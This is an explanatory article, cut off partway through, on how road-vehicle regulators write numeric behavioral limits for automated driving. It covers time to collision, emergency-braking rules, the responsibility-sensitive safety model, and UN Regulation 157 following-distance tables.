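# How regulators write numeric limits on the behavior of autonomous systems, and whether AI agents can be limited the same way

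## Measuring dangerous driving: time to collision and the first numeric rules

Vehicle regulators have always written numeric rules for things like headlamp brightness, mirror angles and stopping distances, which an inspector can check on a vehicle with a human driver. Since about 2012, they have also written numeric rules for what a vehicle does by itself, such as how many seconds before a likely crash a truck may start to brake, or up to what speed a car must stop short of a pedestrian without its driver's help. A number that separates acceptable from unacceptable behavior by a system in a stated situation is called a *behavioral threshold*.

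The first numeric rules covered emergency braking. Automated driving systems (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task for a sustained time, came later and needed many more numeric limits. Governments now also have to decide how to limit AI agents, which are general-purpose AI models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Road traffic is one of the few fields where officials have spent years trying to define acceptable machine behavior in numbers, and their failures are documented along with their successes.

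### What a number in a rule can do

Most of the examples here come from two rules on automatic emergency braking. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012) covers trucks and buses. The US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127 covers cars and light trucks. Its current text is in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, under the title *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*.

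Both rules also contain requirements other than behavioral thresholds. The US standard requires the collision warning symbol to be red and steady, and the warning tone to have a pitch of at least 800 hertz. These are design requirements, because they specify the equipment rather than the car's behavior in traffic. An annex to the European regulation requires the manufacturer to document its electronics and analyze how the system behaves when a part fails. This is a process duty, and the annex states that it contains no performance criteria. Neither rule sets an outcome target, such as a maximum number of crashes or deaths. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that its standard would save at least 362 lives a year, but carmakers are not legally required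 to achieve that number.

Behavioral thresholds themselves do different work depending on where they sit in a rule:

- A **trigger for action** obliges the system to do something once a value is reached. Heavy trucks in Europe must warn the driver at least 1.4 seconds before they start to brake hard.
- A **limit on action** forbids something. The same trucks may not start to brake hard while a collision is still more than 3.0 seconds away.
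- An **assumption about others** fixes how badly other road users may behave before the system is excused. In the US tests the car ahead brakes at between 0.3 and 0.5 g (g being the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s²), and a manufacturer need not prove anything about a car that brakes harder.
- A **pass mark** states the result that a test must show, such as no contact with the car ahead.

How a rule uses a number matters as much as the number's value. A three-second trigger would require every truck to start braking three seconds before a predicted collision, whereas a three-second limit only forbids the truck from braking earlier and lets it wait longer.

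### Who writes vehicle rules, and for which conditions

Much of the world's vehicle law comes from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body of the UN Economic Commission for Europe usually called WP.29. The European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan, among others, apply its regulations. These regulations work by *type approval*, meaning that an authority must certify a vehicle type before anyone may sell it. In the European Commission's braking regulation, which is typical, the manufacturer applies and describes its system, a technical service runs the tests, and the authority issues or refuses an approval number.

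In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards, and NHTSA can later buy vehicles, test them and order a recall. US law also requires that the standards be practicable and "stated in objective terms", as NHTSA notes in its final rule. A company that certifies its own vehicles needs a test whose result doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. An approval authority can leave some details open. In the European braking test, for example, the manufacturer and the technical service agree how heavily to load the truck.

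Every threshold also assumes certain conditions. Engineers call the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which a system is designed to work its *operational design domain* (ODD). *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023) formally treats the ODD as the set of states in which the vehicle should function, where each state describes traffic at one moment, including positions, speeds, weather and road shape. Test conditions are usually narrower than the ODD. NHTSA tests emergency braking on dry, solid pavement, between 0 and 40 °C, with no rain or fog, so passing doesn't show how well a car brakes on ice.

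### Time to collision and time gap

The most common yardstick in these rules is *time to collision* (TTC), the gap between two road users divided by their closing speed. It gives the seconds left if neither changes speed or course. A car that is 20 m behind another and 5 m/s faster has

TTC = 20 m ÷ 5 m/s = 4 s.

The *time gap*, which much of the literature calls time headway, is the same distance divided by the follower's own speed. *Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* (Raiyn, 2025) gives both definitions. If the following car in the example is doing 25 m/s (90 km/h), its time gap is 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8 s, even though it would take four seconds to hit the car ahead if nothing changed.

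When both cars travel at the same speed, the closing speed is zero and the TTC is infinite, however small the gap. A car 20 m behind another at 90 km/h therefore counts as safe by this measure, although most driving instructors would say it is following too closely.

Raiyn also points out a related weakness, that TTC assumes constant speed. The faster the closing speed is rising, the more TTC overestimates the time left. Suppose the leading car in that pair brakes at 6 m/s². One second later it is 6 m/s slower and the gap has shrunk to 17 m, so the formula gives a TTC of 2.8 s. But the leader is still braking, and if the follower does nothing, the cars will touch in about 1.6 s.

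TTC also doesn't measure how hard a vehicle must brake to avoid a collision. If the car ahead holds its speed, the required deceleration is the closing speed divided by twice the TTC. With a closing speed of 5 m/s and a gap of 10 m, the TTC is two seconds, and gentle braking of 1.25 m/s² is enough. At 25 m/s, the same TTC requires 6.25 m/s², which is emergency braking. Regulators who wanted to use TTC therefore had to tie it to a speed or add a second number.

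### Why researchers counted near-misses

The usual way to measure a road's safety is to count its crashes, as Gettman, Pu and colleagues (2008) noted in a report on the alternatives for the US Federal Highway Administration. But crashes are rare. Even at a busy urban intersection, an observer may need several years of data for a decent estimate, according to *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions* by Davis, Hourdos and Xiong. Researchers therefore looked for *surrogate measures*, such as TTC, which stand in for crashes and occur often enough to count.

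Traffic engineers usually credit Perkins and Harris, in 1968, with the first use of "traffic conflicts" for this purpose. A conflict is an encounter in which road users come so close that they risk a collision unless somebody changes course or speed. Early definitions relied on observers' judgment. Guttinger, for instance, counted a conflict with a pedestrian as serious if someone reacted suddenly at a distance of about a metre or less. Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, proposed a more objective scale based on the time left until collision, or time to collision (TTC). During an encounter, TTC falls, reaches a minimum when somebody brakes or swerves, and rises again. The minimum shows how close the road users came to a crash.

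Swedish researchers measured time to collision (TTC) at the moment a road user began to react, and at first counted a conflict as serious if it was below 1.5 s. They estimated on the order of one crash per 100,000 of these serious conflicts. At that rate, an intersection with 50 serious conflicts a day would have a crash about once in five and a half years, while an observer could collect a usable count of conflicts within a week. The Swedish group found that the 1.5 s limit did not work at rural intersections, where traffic is faster, and that it had to take speed into account. By 2006 Svensson and Hydén were grading severity by the ratio of TTC to closing speed. That ratio falls as the braking needed to avoid the crash rises, which deals with the third weakness above.

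### Does a low TTC predict crashes?

The evidence that Davis and colleagues collect suggests that traffic conflicts are only loosely related to crashes. Some studies from the 1980s found more crashes where there were more conflicts. Two more comprehensive ones, by Cooper and by Migletz and co-workers, found that crashes rose with conflicts in some places, fell in others, and showed no relation to them elsewhere. A later US study that recorded the everyday driving of 100 instrumented cars gave better support for a link. It found that conflicts, near-crashes and crashes formed a rough pyramid, with many mild events at the base and few severe ones at the top.

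Ezra Hauer, a road-safety statistician, explained in 1982 why conflict counts might correlate weakly with crashes even if the idea was sound. The expected number of crashes is the number of conflicts multiplied by the share of conflicts that end in a crash. The method depends on that share being stable. If it differs from place to place, or if a study mixes mild conflicts with severe ones, even a perfect count of conflicts predicts crashes badly.

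Another approach extrapolates instead of using the ratio. In 1996, Campbell and co-workers fitted extreme-value curves to data from instrumented cars, using distance, TTC and available reaction time. A collision occurs when any of these reaches zero. All of the fitted curves gave crashes a probability of zero, which is plainly wrong. One explanation is that crashes and ordinary driving belong to different populations. A driver looking at a phone is doing something different from a driver following a little closely, and no amount of data on close following will reveal the phone use.

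In the causal model of Davis and colleagues, evasive action by the people involved also determines how many conflicts become crashes, and a crash can develop from almost any starting situation, even a mild one. A ratio of crashes to conflicts measured on human drivers therefore reflects human reaction times and lapses. An automated vehicle that reacts sooner, or that fails to see a certain kind of object at all, will have a different ratio, so a TTC limit that marks real danger for people may be too strict or too lax for it.

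Researchers have not settled on a better metric than TTC. In work funded by NHTSA, Singh and colleagues compared 33 safety metrics published between 1967 and 2022, in 51 variants, on the simplest task available, following another vehicle on a straight road. They applied all of them to the same recordings of normal motorway driving and of crashes and near-misses, and measured how far each pair agreed, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). The average was 0.650, with a wide spread. They conclude that the field has no accepted metric or set of metrics after more than half a century of work. TTC remains among the most widely used. It is easy to compute from two quantities that a radar measures directly, and a lawyer can write it in one line.

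### Europe, 2012: trucks and buses

The European Commission's regulation defines time to collision (TTC) in one line, as the distance between the test vehicle and its target divided by their relative speed "at an instant in time". It then uses TTC to limit when a truck may brake by itself. The system goes through a warning phase, then an emergency braking phase, which begins when the system demands a deceleration of at least 4 m/s². The emergency braking phase may not begin until the TTC has fallen to 3.0 s or less. Elsewhere, the regulation explains that a truck should not brake by itself in situations where its driver would not recognize a collision coming. The driver must also be able to interrupt the braking.

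In the main test, a truck approaches a stationary car at 80 km/h from at least 120 m away. The stricter of two sets of requirements applied to new vehicle types from November 2016. Under it, a heavy truck must give one warning at least 1.4 s before emergency braking and a second kind of warning at least 0.8 s before. It must then slow by at least 20 km/h before it hits the car. Lighter trucks and buses must slow by at least 10 km/h.

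So a truck can pass this test and still hit the car at 60 km/h. At 80 km/h, a TTC of 3.0 s corresponds to a distance of 67 m. A truck that started braking there at a constant 4 m/s² would stop in 62 m, just short of the car (ignoring the time that brakes need to build up pressure). To lose only 20 km/h at the same rate, it could wait until it was 27 m away, with a TTC of 1.2 s. The regulation sets how early the truck may start braking and how much speed it must lose, but lets the manufacturer choose when braking starts between 3.0 and 1.2 s.

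The companion test uses a moving car as the target and is much stricter. For heavy trucks, the car ahead travels at 12 km/h, and the truck must not touch it. A truck that decelerates at 4 m/s² must therefore start braking by the time the TTC falls to about 2.4 s. The no-contact requirement thus affects when the truck brakes, although the formal limit on early braking is still a TTC of 3.0 s.

A system that brakes too readily would do well in both tests, so a third test checks for false alarms. The truck drives at 50 km/h between two parked cars 4.5 m apart, and the system must neither warn nor brake. Regulators have had to strike the same balance between acting too late and acting without cause in nearly every later rule on automated driving.

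US regulators have been slower with heavy vehicles. In July 2026 the Department of Transportation was still preparing a supplementary proposal for emergency braking on heavy trucks (Safety+Health, *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging*, 2026). But the US rules for cars went further than Europe's earlier rules for trucks.

### The United States, 2024: no contact

In 2019 nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people in the United States, and motor vehicles killed 6,272 pedestrians. Carmakers had already promised in 2016 to fit emergency braking voluntarily, and about 90 percent of new light vehicles had it by 2022. NHTSA nevertheless judged the promise too weak, because it covered only low speeds, while the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen above 40 km/h. FMVSS 127, which the agency issued in May 2024, replaces "significantly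 slower" with "no contact". These are the speeds at which a car must avoid touching the target, according to the text in the eCFR:

| Situation | Car brakes unaided | Driver also brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead | 10–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Car ahead doing 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Car ahead at the same speed, then braking at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 and 80 km/h | 50 and 80 km/h |
| Adult crossing the road | 10–60 km/h | – |
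| Child crossing from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | – |
| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 km/h | – |
| Adult walking along the road | 10–65 km/h | – |

NHTSA may test at any speed within a range, and the standard does not allow even occasional contact. Several of the pedestrian tests take place in near-total darkness, at 0.2 lux or less, because 77 percent of pedestrian deaths occur in the dark.

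TTC has a smaller role here than in Europe. It only sets where a test begins, which is 5.0 s from a vehicle (111 m from a stopped car at 80 km/h) or 4.0 s from a pedestrian. The manufacturer decides when the car brakes, as long as the car does not hit anything. The test with a braking lead car also covers the case that TTC misses. The two cars start at equal speed, so TTC is infinite, but they can be as little as 12 m apart, a time gap of 0.54 s at 80 km/h.

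The standard also limits how much braking the car may add automatically. When the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, or passes between two parked cars, its automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to the deceleration from the driver's own braking. The standard sets no pass mark for speeds above 100 km/h. A car must still brake for a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 145 km/h if a collision is "imminent", but the standard does not define "imminent" in seconds.

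Whether carmakers can meet the pass marks is now in dispute. In November 2024 NHTSA answered their petitions in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). It corrected some details, rejected the other requests and kept the deadline of September 2029. A court challenge has been on hold since February 2025, according to Harris, Cheatum and Brown's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026). On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline to September 2031. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light.

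In 2024 the same agency had cited 2019 and 2020 models that repeatedly avoided contact, and had called higher performance practicable on that basis. Both findings can be true. Many cars pass many runs, but it is much harder to certify a car to a rule that forbids any contact at any speed in a range, in daylight and darkness. On 2 December 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety announced in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that all 20 companies had kept their voluntary promise to install automatic braking on nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. The open question is what numeric limits to set for how well the brakes must work.

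Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety opposes the extension in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). Quoted in Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026), the group calls it "an unnecessary delay" and finds it confounding that the department is also hurrying driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking, onto the road. NHTSA is taking comments for 60 days after publication and has specifically asked for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule.

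## Responsibility-sensitive safety: a formula for careful driving, from 2017

Emergency-braking rules apply when a crash is already close. They barely cover how a car should drive before that point, and time to collision (TTC) doesn't help much there, because it misses close following at similar speeds. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) gives an extreme example in which a car drives at 10 m/s (36 km/h) behind another at 9.99 m/s. A system that brakes at a TTC of two seconds would do nothing until the cars were 2 cm apart.

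*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed an alternative to TTC called *responsibility-sensitive safety* (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving built on safe distances and required responses. All three authors worked at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance cameras and software that Intel bought in 2017. The RSS distance is the gap a car needs to avoid a collision if the car ahead suddenly brakes. With plausible values for braking and response time, the two cars above would have to be about 9 m apart.

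### The duty of care as mathematics

Tort law, the law of compensation for harm, imposes a *duty of care*, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could injure others. Courts decide what was reasonable case by case, after the accident. The designers of an automated car need an answer beforehand. RSS is one interpretation of the duty, written as definitions and inequalities.

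Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aimed for an automated car that never causes a crash and that can make up for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. They did not try to guarantee that it would never be in a crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles on every side, can do nothing if one of them steers into it. They also rejected proof by test driving, which they estimated would take billions of miles.

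"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" sets three requirements for its interpretation of the law. The interpretation must be *sound*, meaning that it agrees with how people understand the law. It must be *useful*, meaning that it doesn't make cars so cautious that they hold up traffic, as a car would if it changed lanes in dense traffic only when nobody else had to slow down. It must also be *efficiently verifiable*, so that engineers can prove that a car follows it. This proof is difficult because an action that looks harmless can make a crash unavoidable several seconds later, and nobody can check every possible future.

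The model formalizes five rules:

1. Do not hit another vehicle from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way.
4. Be careful where you cannot see well.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

Any driving instructor would know these rules. The paper's contribution is to turn each one into conditions on positions, speeds and accelerations.

### The safe distance

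The simplest case is a single lane with one car behind another. The lead car suddenly brakes hard. The following car needs some time to respond and, in the worst case, is accelerating when the braking starts. It then brakes until it stops. The safe distance *d* is the smallest gap at which the two cars do not collide:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

Here *v* is the following car's speed and *u* is the lead car's speed. The following car's response time is ρ (rho), and *a* is its maximum acceleration during that time. The following car then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the lead car brakes at no more than *B*. The first two terms are the distance the following car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the lead car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

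A situation is *dangerous* when the gap is smaller than *d*. The following car must then make a *proper response*. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate at more than *a*. Then it must brake at a rate of at least *b* until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stationary car may not set off while the situation is dangerous.

A computer can check the condition at any instant, because every quantity in it is either a current measurement or a fixed parameter. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, compares the safe distance to a precondition in programming theory, which guarantees a correct result if it holds before the program runs. Likewise, if the gap is safe now, the proper response will keep the car safe later.

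### Why a complying car does not hit the car ahead

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this by induction. They divide the journey into intervals and show that the first has no collision and ends with a safe gap. They then show the same for any interval that begins with a safe gap.

The first interval lasts until the car sets off. A stationary car has not run into anyone, and it starts with a safe gap because it may not set off in a dangerous situation. If the gap stays safe for the rest of the journey, there is no collision, since two cars cannot touch without first coming closer than the safe distance. If the gap becomes too small, it must first shrink to the safe distance. At that moment the following car has just enough room for a proper response, because the formula allows for exactly that response against the hardest braking assumed in the model. The car therefore either regains a safe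 gap or stops in time. If it stops, it waits until the gap is safe, and the next interval begins.

Checking the gap at the beginning and at the end of the braking is enough to rule out a collision while both cars are still moving. The proof assumes that *b* is smaller than *B*, so the lead car brakes harder. Once the two cars have the same speed, the lead car is slower from then on, and the gap keeps shrinking until both stop.

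The guarantee depends on these assumptions:

- The lead car never brakes harder than *B* and never rolls backward.
- The following car responds within the time ρ and its brakes really achieve *b*.
- Its sensors measure the gap and both speeds correctly.
- No other vehicle moves into the gap.

The paper extends the proof to several lanes, junctions and hidden road users, and concludes that there would be no collisions if everyone followed the rules. In their 2018 follow-up, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that crashes could still result from failed brakes, software bugs or a car the sensors miss.

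### The parameters decide how careful the car is

The table compares two cars, each following a lead car that can brake at 8 m/s². All the cars drive at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s). Car 1 responds in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s². Car 2 responds in 1 s and brakes at 4 m/s². Both following cars may accelerate at 2 m/s² before they respond. The values are illustrative and do not come from any regulation.

| Part of the formula | Car 1 | Car 2 |
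|---|---|---|
| Distance at present speed before braking | 8.3 m | 16.7 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | 0.3 m | 1.0 m |
| Following car's braking distance | 26.0 m | 43.6 m |
| Lead car's braking distance (subtracted) | −17.4 m | −17.4 m |
| **Safe distance** | **17.2 m** | **43.9 m** |

With the same formula and speeds, one car must stay two and a half times as far back as the other, a time gap of 2.6 s instead of 1.0 s. A law that required cars to comply with RSS but did not fix the parameters would therefore do very little to limit how close a car may drive.

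The manufacturer can measure the numbers that describe the automated car itself, but the figure for the lead car's braking is an assumption. If regulators raised it from 8 to 10 m/s², Car 1 would have to stay 21 m behind instead of 17 m. If they left it at 8 m/s² and the lead car braked at 10 m/s², Car 1 could stay 17 m behind and still hit the lead car at about 23 km/h without having broken any rule.

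Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. If a car prepares for harder braking by the vehicles ahead, fewer situations fall outside the model, but the car drives more defensively. If it assumed infinite braking, it would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which for Car 1 would mean a gap of 35 m. They argue that regulators should set the parameters, because these determine what any driver, human or automated, may expect of others. The values could differ between human drivers and automated cars, and between dry roads, wet roads and ice.

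The main lesson of RSS for anyone who writes behavioral thresholds is that mathematics can derive a safe distance from assumptions about the world, but it can't determine how much bad behavior by others a careful driver should be ready for. That is a policy choice, and RSS expresses it as a few numbers that people can debate in public.

### Who is responsible for a crash

RSS treats sideways movement much like following another car. Two cars side by side are a safe distance apart if both could drift toward each other during the response time, then correct, and still have some room between them. A situation is dangerous only if the gap is too small both lengthwise and sideways. The required response then depends on which gap became unsafe last. If a car moves toward another driving straight beside it, the sideways gap becomes unsafe last, and the first car must stop moving over.

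Under these definitions, a road user is to blame for a crash if he or she did not make the proper response. When everyone can see everyone else, at least one party to any collision must have broken a rule. If the other car keeps moving over, the fifth rule requires even the car that is in the right to brake or swerve, provided that this doesn't endanger anyone else. Similarly, a car with a green light has priority but may not hit a vehicle that is stuck in the junction.

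Researchers outside Mobileye have used the model to sort crashes by blame. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. A learning algorithm controlled the pedestrian and the car's sensor errors, and searched for the most likely ways to produce a collision. Without RSS, it mostly found crashes that were not the car's fault, such as a pedestrian walking into the side of a passing car. When the researchers rewarded it only for crashes in which the car had responded improperly under RSS, it found more instructive failures, including one in which sensor errors caused the car to drive into a pedestrian without stopping.

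In one example from Corso and colleagues, the simulated car brakes hard but the pedestrian still collides with its front corner, and the car's behavior counts as proper at every step. They applied only the distance rules, without the duty to take evasive action, so the car might have had to do more under the full model. An authority that checked only for proper responses would still record no fault in a crash that injured someone, so regulators who care about injuries as well as blame need a second measure.

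A car that prepared for a vehicle to emerge at any speed from behind every building could never pull out of a side street. RSS therefore lets designers assume that hidden vehicles stay below a certain speed, which depends on the place and on who has priority, and that hidden pedestrians will not suddenly cut in front of the car. Once a hidden vehicle or pedestrian comes into view, the ordinary rules apply.

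Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also discuss a crash in which nobody is clearly to blame. A car follows another on a motorway at a safe distance. The lead car swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle, which the following car cannot avoid. To prevent such a crash at 108 km/h, the following car would need a gap of about 45 m even with excellent brakes, which they consider incompatible with normal motorway driving. They therefore permit the following car to assume that the lead car is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead. This means the following car broke no rule when it crashed. The lead car did break one, by getting too close to the stationary vehicle, but it was not in the crash.

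### Ice, hills and other people's brakes

The most detailed criticism comes from a project that Intel itself funded. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk of Edge Case Research, a safety company, and Jack Weast of Intel tested whether the RSS distance works on real roads. They confirmed the formula for common situations but found a gap in it.

The original formula has a gap when the following car has better brakes than the lead car. Suppose Car 1 can brake at 8 m/s² and the car ahead at only 4 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of zero, because Car 1 would stop sooner. But the lead car is already slowing while Car 1 is still responding, and if they start less than about 1.9 m apart, they will collide while both are still moving. The original proof excludes this case by assuming the lead car brakes harder. Yet the 2017 paper suggests giving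 automated cars a higher braking value than human drivers, which makes this case more likely. Koopman and colleagues supplied an extra formula to cover it.

A more serious problem is that a car can brake only as hard as its tires grip the road. On a level, snowy road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, that is at most 2.9 m/s². A 10 percent downhill slope reduces this by about a third, to 2.0 m/s². In a bend, turning also uses some of the grip. Two cars on the same road may also have different grip, for instance if the lead car brakes on a cleared track in the snow while the following car slides on ice beside it. If Car 1 kept its 17 m distance but could brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 6, it could hit the car ahead at about 45 km/h.

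An automated car also cannot determine how well the vehicle ahead can brake. That depends on the brakes and tires, which the owner may have upgraded, and on how hard the driver can press the pedal. The automated car's own braking ability is uncertain too, since worn tires, hot brakes or water from a puddle can reduce it.

Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe following distance for two cars at 90 km/h under different assumptions about braking. On a good road, with a lead car that brakes at up to 1 g and a following car that manages at least 0.6 g, the distance is about 40 m. Across all the cases they calculated, it ranges from 1.4 m to 727 m, so a car that always kept the worst-case distance would leave more than half a kilometer even on a dry summer day.

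RSS's proponents accept much of this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already written that a following car needs an agreed assumption about the lead car's braking because it cannot know how hard that car can brake. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, argues that without such an assumption, every car would have to leave enough distance for the best brakes on any vehicle, such as a race car. Weast regards the parameters as a way to adapt driving to local expectations, which may differ between Germany and Italy.

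This is a good defense of having assumptions, but it also limits the proof, which shows only that a car is safe as long as the numbers hold. An authority would need data on real brakes, roads and drivers to judge how often the numbers are wrong and whether 8 m/s² is a sensible assumption.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the car's operational design domain (ODD) into many small "micro-ODDs". One might be a flat, dry motorway within a narrow range of speeds, another an icy hill. Engineers would calculate a separate safe distance for each and test it on a track. The car would switch between them as conditions change, and could switch in advance, for example before a bridge in near-freezing weather. The same method would help with hidden pedestrians. Traffic would stop if cars treated every parked vehicle as hiding a child about to run out, but a car should slow down immediately if a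 ball rolls into the road.

This would make the distances much more practical, but the car would have to recognize which conditions it is in, and the proof does not cover a wrong guess. The paper acknowledges this and leaves the mathematics of switching to future work. The regulator's job would also be harder, because it would have to approve a table of limits instead of one, as well as the software that chooses among them.

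The proof also doesn't cover sensor errors. Weast proposes installing two separate systems, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), each able to drive the car alone. If each failed dangerously once in 10,000 hours, Weast says, both would fail together once in 100 million hours. That figure is valid only if the failures are independent, but heavy rain or snow can affect both systems at once.

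### Standards without values

RSS first spread through industry. According to a Mobileye fact sheet, Baidu built it into Apollo, its automated driving platform. Intel (2019) announced that the China ITS Industry Alliance, an industry body for intelligent transport, had approved a proposal to base a standard on the model. The result, which Mobileye lists as standard 0116-2019, is an alliance standard rather than a government regulation and covers technical requirements for safe decision-making by automated vehicles.

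The best-known effort is IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE. Weast was to lead the work, with RSS as its starting point, according to Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*. Mobileye reported at the time that the working group also included Google, Nvidia and Uber, and that the project was originally called "A Formal Model for Safety Considerations in Automated Vehicle Decision Making".

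The standard that IEEE published in April 2022 lists assumptions about other road users that designers must take into account, whichever formal model they use. A presentation from shortly before publication describes the scenarios (IEEE, 2022). When a car follows another, for example, its designers must consider that the vehicle ahead may brake at any rate up to a maximum. The standard represents this maximum by a symbol and gives no value for it. It also sets no pass marks and excludes errors of perception and prediction from its scope.

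The group reviewed 30 documents for realistic values, and the results show why agreement is difficult. For the top speed of a person crossing the road at an intersection, the sources that IEEE cites range from 4.6 m/s to 12.4 m/s, and the higher figure is about as fast as the world's best sprinters. The standard defines "reasonably foreseeable" behavior as technically possible and occurring at a credible or measurable rate, but someone still has to decide how rare an event must be before a car can ignore it.

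IEEE has since extended the standard without changing this approach. A companion guide published in April 2025, IEEE 3321, describes how companies can find and justify values for their own vehicles. An amendment, IEEE 2846a, added scenarios and types of road user in May 2026, according to a status report by IEEE (2026). The eight active voting members now include Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia, but neither Mobileye nor Intel. Government agencies such as the US Department of Transportation occasionally attend as observers. So manufacturers now largely make the choice that the inventors of RSS wanted regulators to make.

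The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, discussed RSS in a 2020 public consultation, *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety*, alongside a rival model from Nvidia, the Safety Force Field, and a metric of its own. It saw some promise in the idea. A car can check whether it is obeying a speed limit much more easily than whether it is driving "recklessly", and a required safe distance is one way to make a rule against reckless driving checkable. Still, NHTSA thought it was probably too early for a binding standard on how automated cars drive. There were no mature systems it could buy and test, and a premature standard might measure the wrong thing and create a false sense of security. RSS also covers only planning, one of the four functions the agency wanted to assess, and leaves out sensing, perception and control of the vehicle.

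As of December 2026, no binding vehicle regulation appears to require the RSS formula. Germany has come closest, by fixing one of the formula's parameters. Its regulation on autonomous vehicles, as quoted by IEEE in 2022, permits the assumption that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². To get approval, manufacturers must declare that their vehicles meet the regulation's functional requirements, according to the text on the legal website Verkehrslexikon. The only other precedent IEEE found at the time was a UN limit on the automated car's own braking, not that of the car ahead, above which braking counts as an emergency maneuver. That limit is 5 m/s².

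The German figure alone does not determine a following distance. In the example above, it would add about 3 m to each car's gap, while the two cars' differences in response time and braking account for 27 m. UN regulators avoided the problem by prescribing the time gaps directly.

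## UN Regulation No. 157: the numbers for automated motorway driving, 2020 to 2025

UN Regulation No. 157 covers *automated lane keeping systems* (ALKS), which steer, accelerate and brake by themselves on motorways. The person in the driver's seat may do other things, such as watch a film on the car's screen, but must be ready to take over when the system signals. The regulation sets minimum following distances in a table. At 60 km/h, the car must stay at least 26.7 m behind the vehicle ahead, a time gap of 1.6 s, regardless of how well it can brake.

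Regulation No. 157 was the first UN regulation for an automated driving system (ADS). WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, adopted it in June 2020, and it entered into force on 22 January 2021. The United Nations lists 57 parties that apply it, including the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, but not the United States, Canada or China.

The original text, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), covers only passenger cars at up to 60 km/h. The United Nations' amended text, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), took effect in January 2023. It allows speeds of up to 130 km/h, permits lane changes and includes buses and trucks. Both versions allow automated driving only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic.

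### A general duty with numbers inside it

The central requirement contains no number. An active system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and it must avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another. The second part closely resembles the fifth rule of responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). A test engineer can hardly test either part until someone decides which collisions are foreseeable and which are preventable.

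The regulation sets numeric limits for a handful of situations: the vehicle ahead brakes, another vehicle cuts in, something blocks the lane, or a pedestrian crosses. In all other situations, the system must limit risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. An annex offers simulated drivers as guidance on what that means.

A car must meet the numeric limits, but it still violates the regulation if it causes a preventable crash in a situation they don't cover. Authorities would find this harder to check before the car goes on sale. The UK Government's *Revised monitoring and control tests and assessment of ALKS against those tests* lists three kinds of evidence for the general duty to avoid preventable crashes: an audit of the manufacturer's safety documents, track tests and a demonstration drive on real roads. Only the track tests produce a clear pass or fail.

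### Following distance

These are the minimum gaps for cars:

| Speed | Minimum time gap | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 km/h | 1.0 s | 2.0 m |
| 10 km/h | 1.1 s | 3.1 m |
| 20 km/h | 1.2 s | 6.7 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.3 s | 10.8 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.4 s | 15.6 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s | 20.8 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s | 26.7 m |

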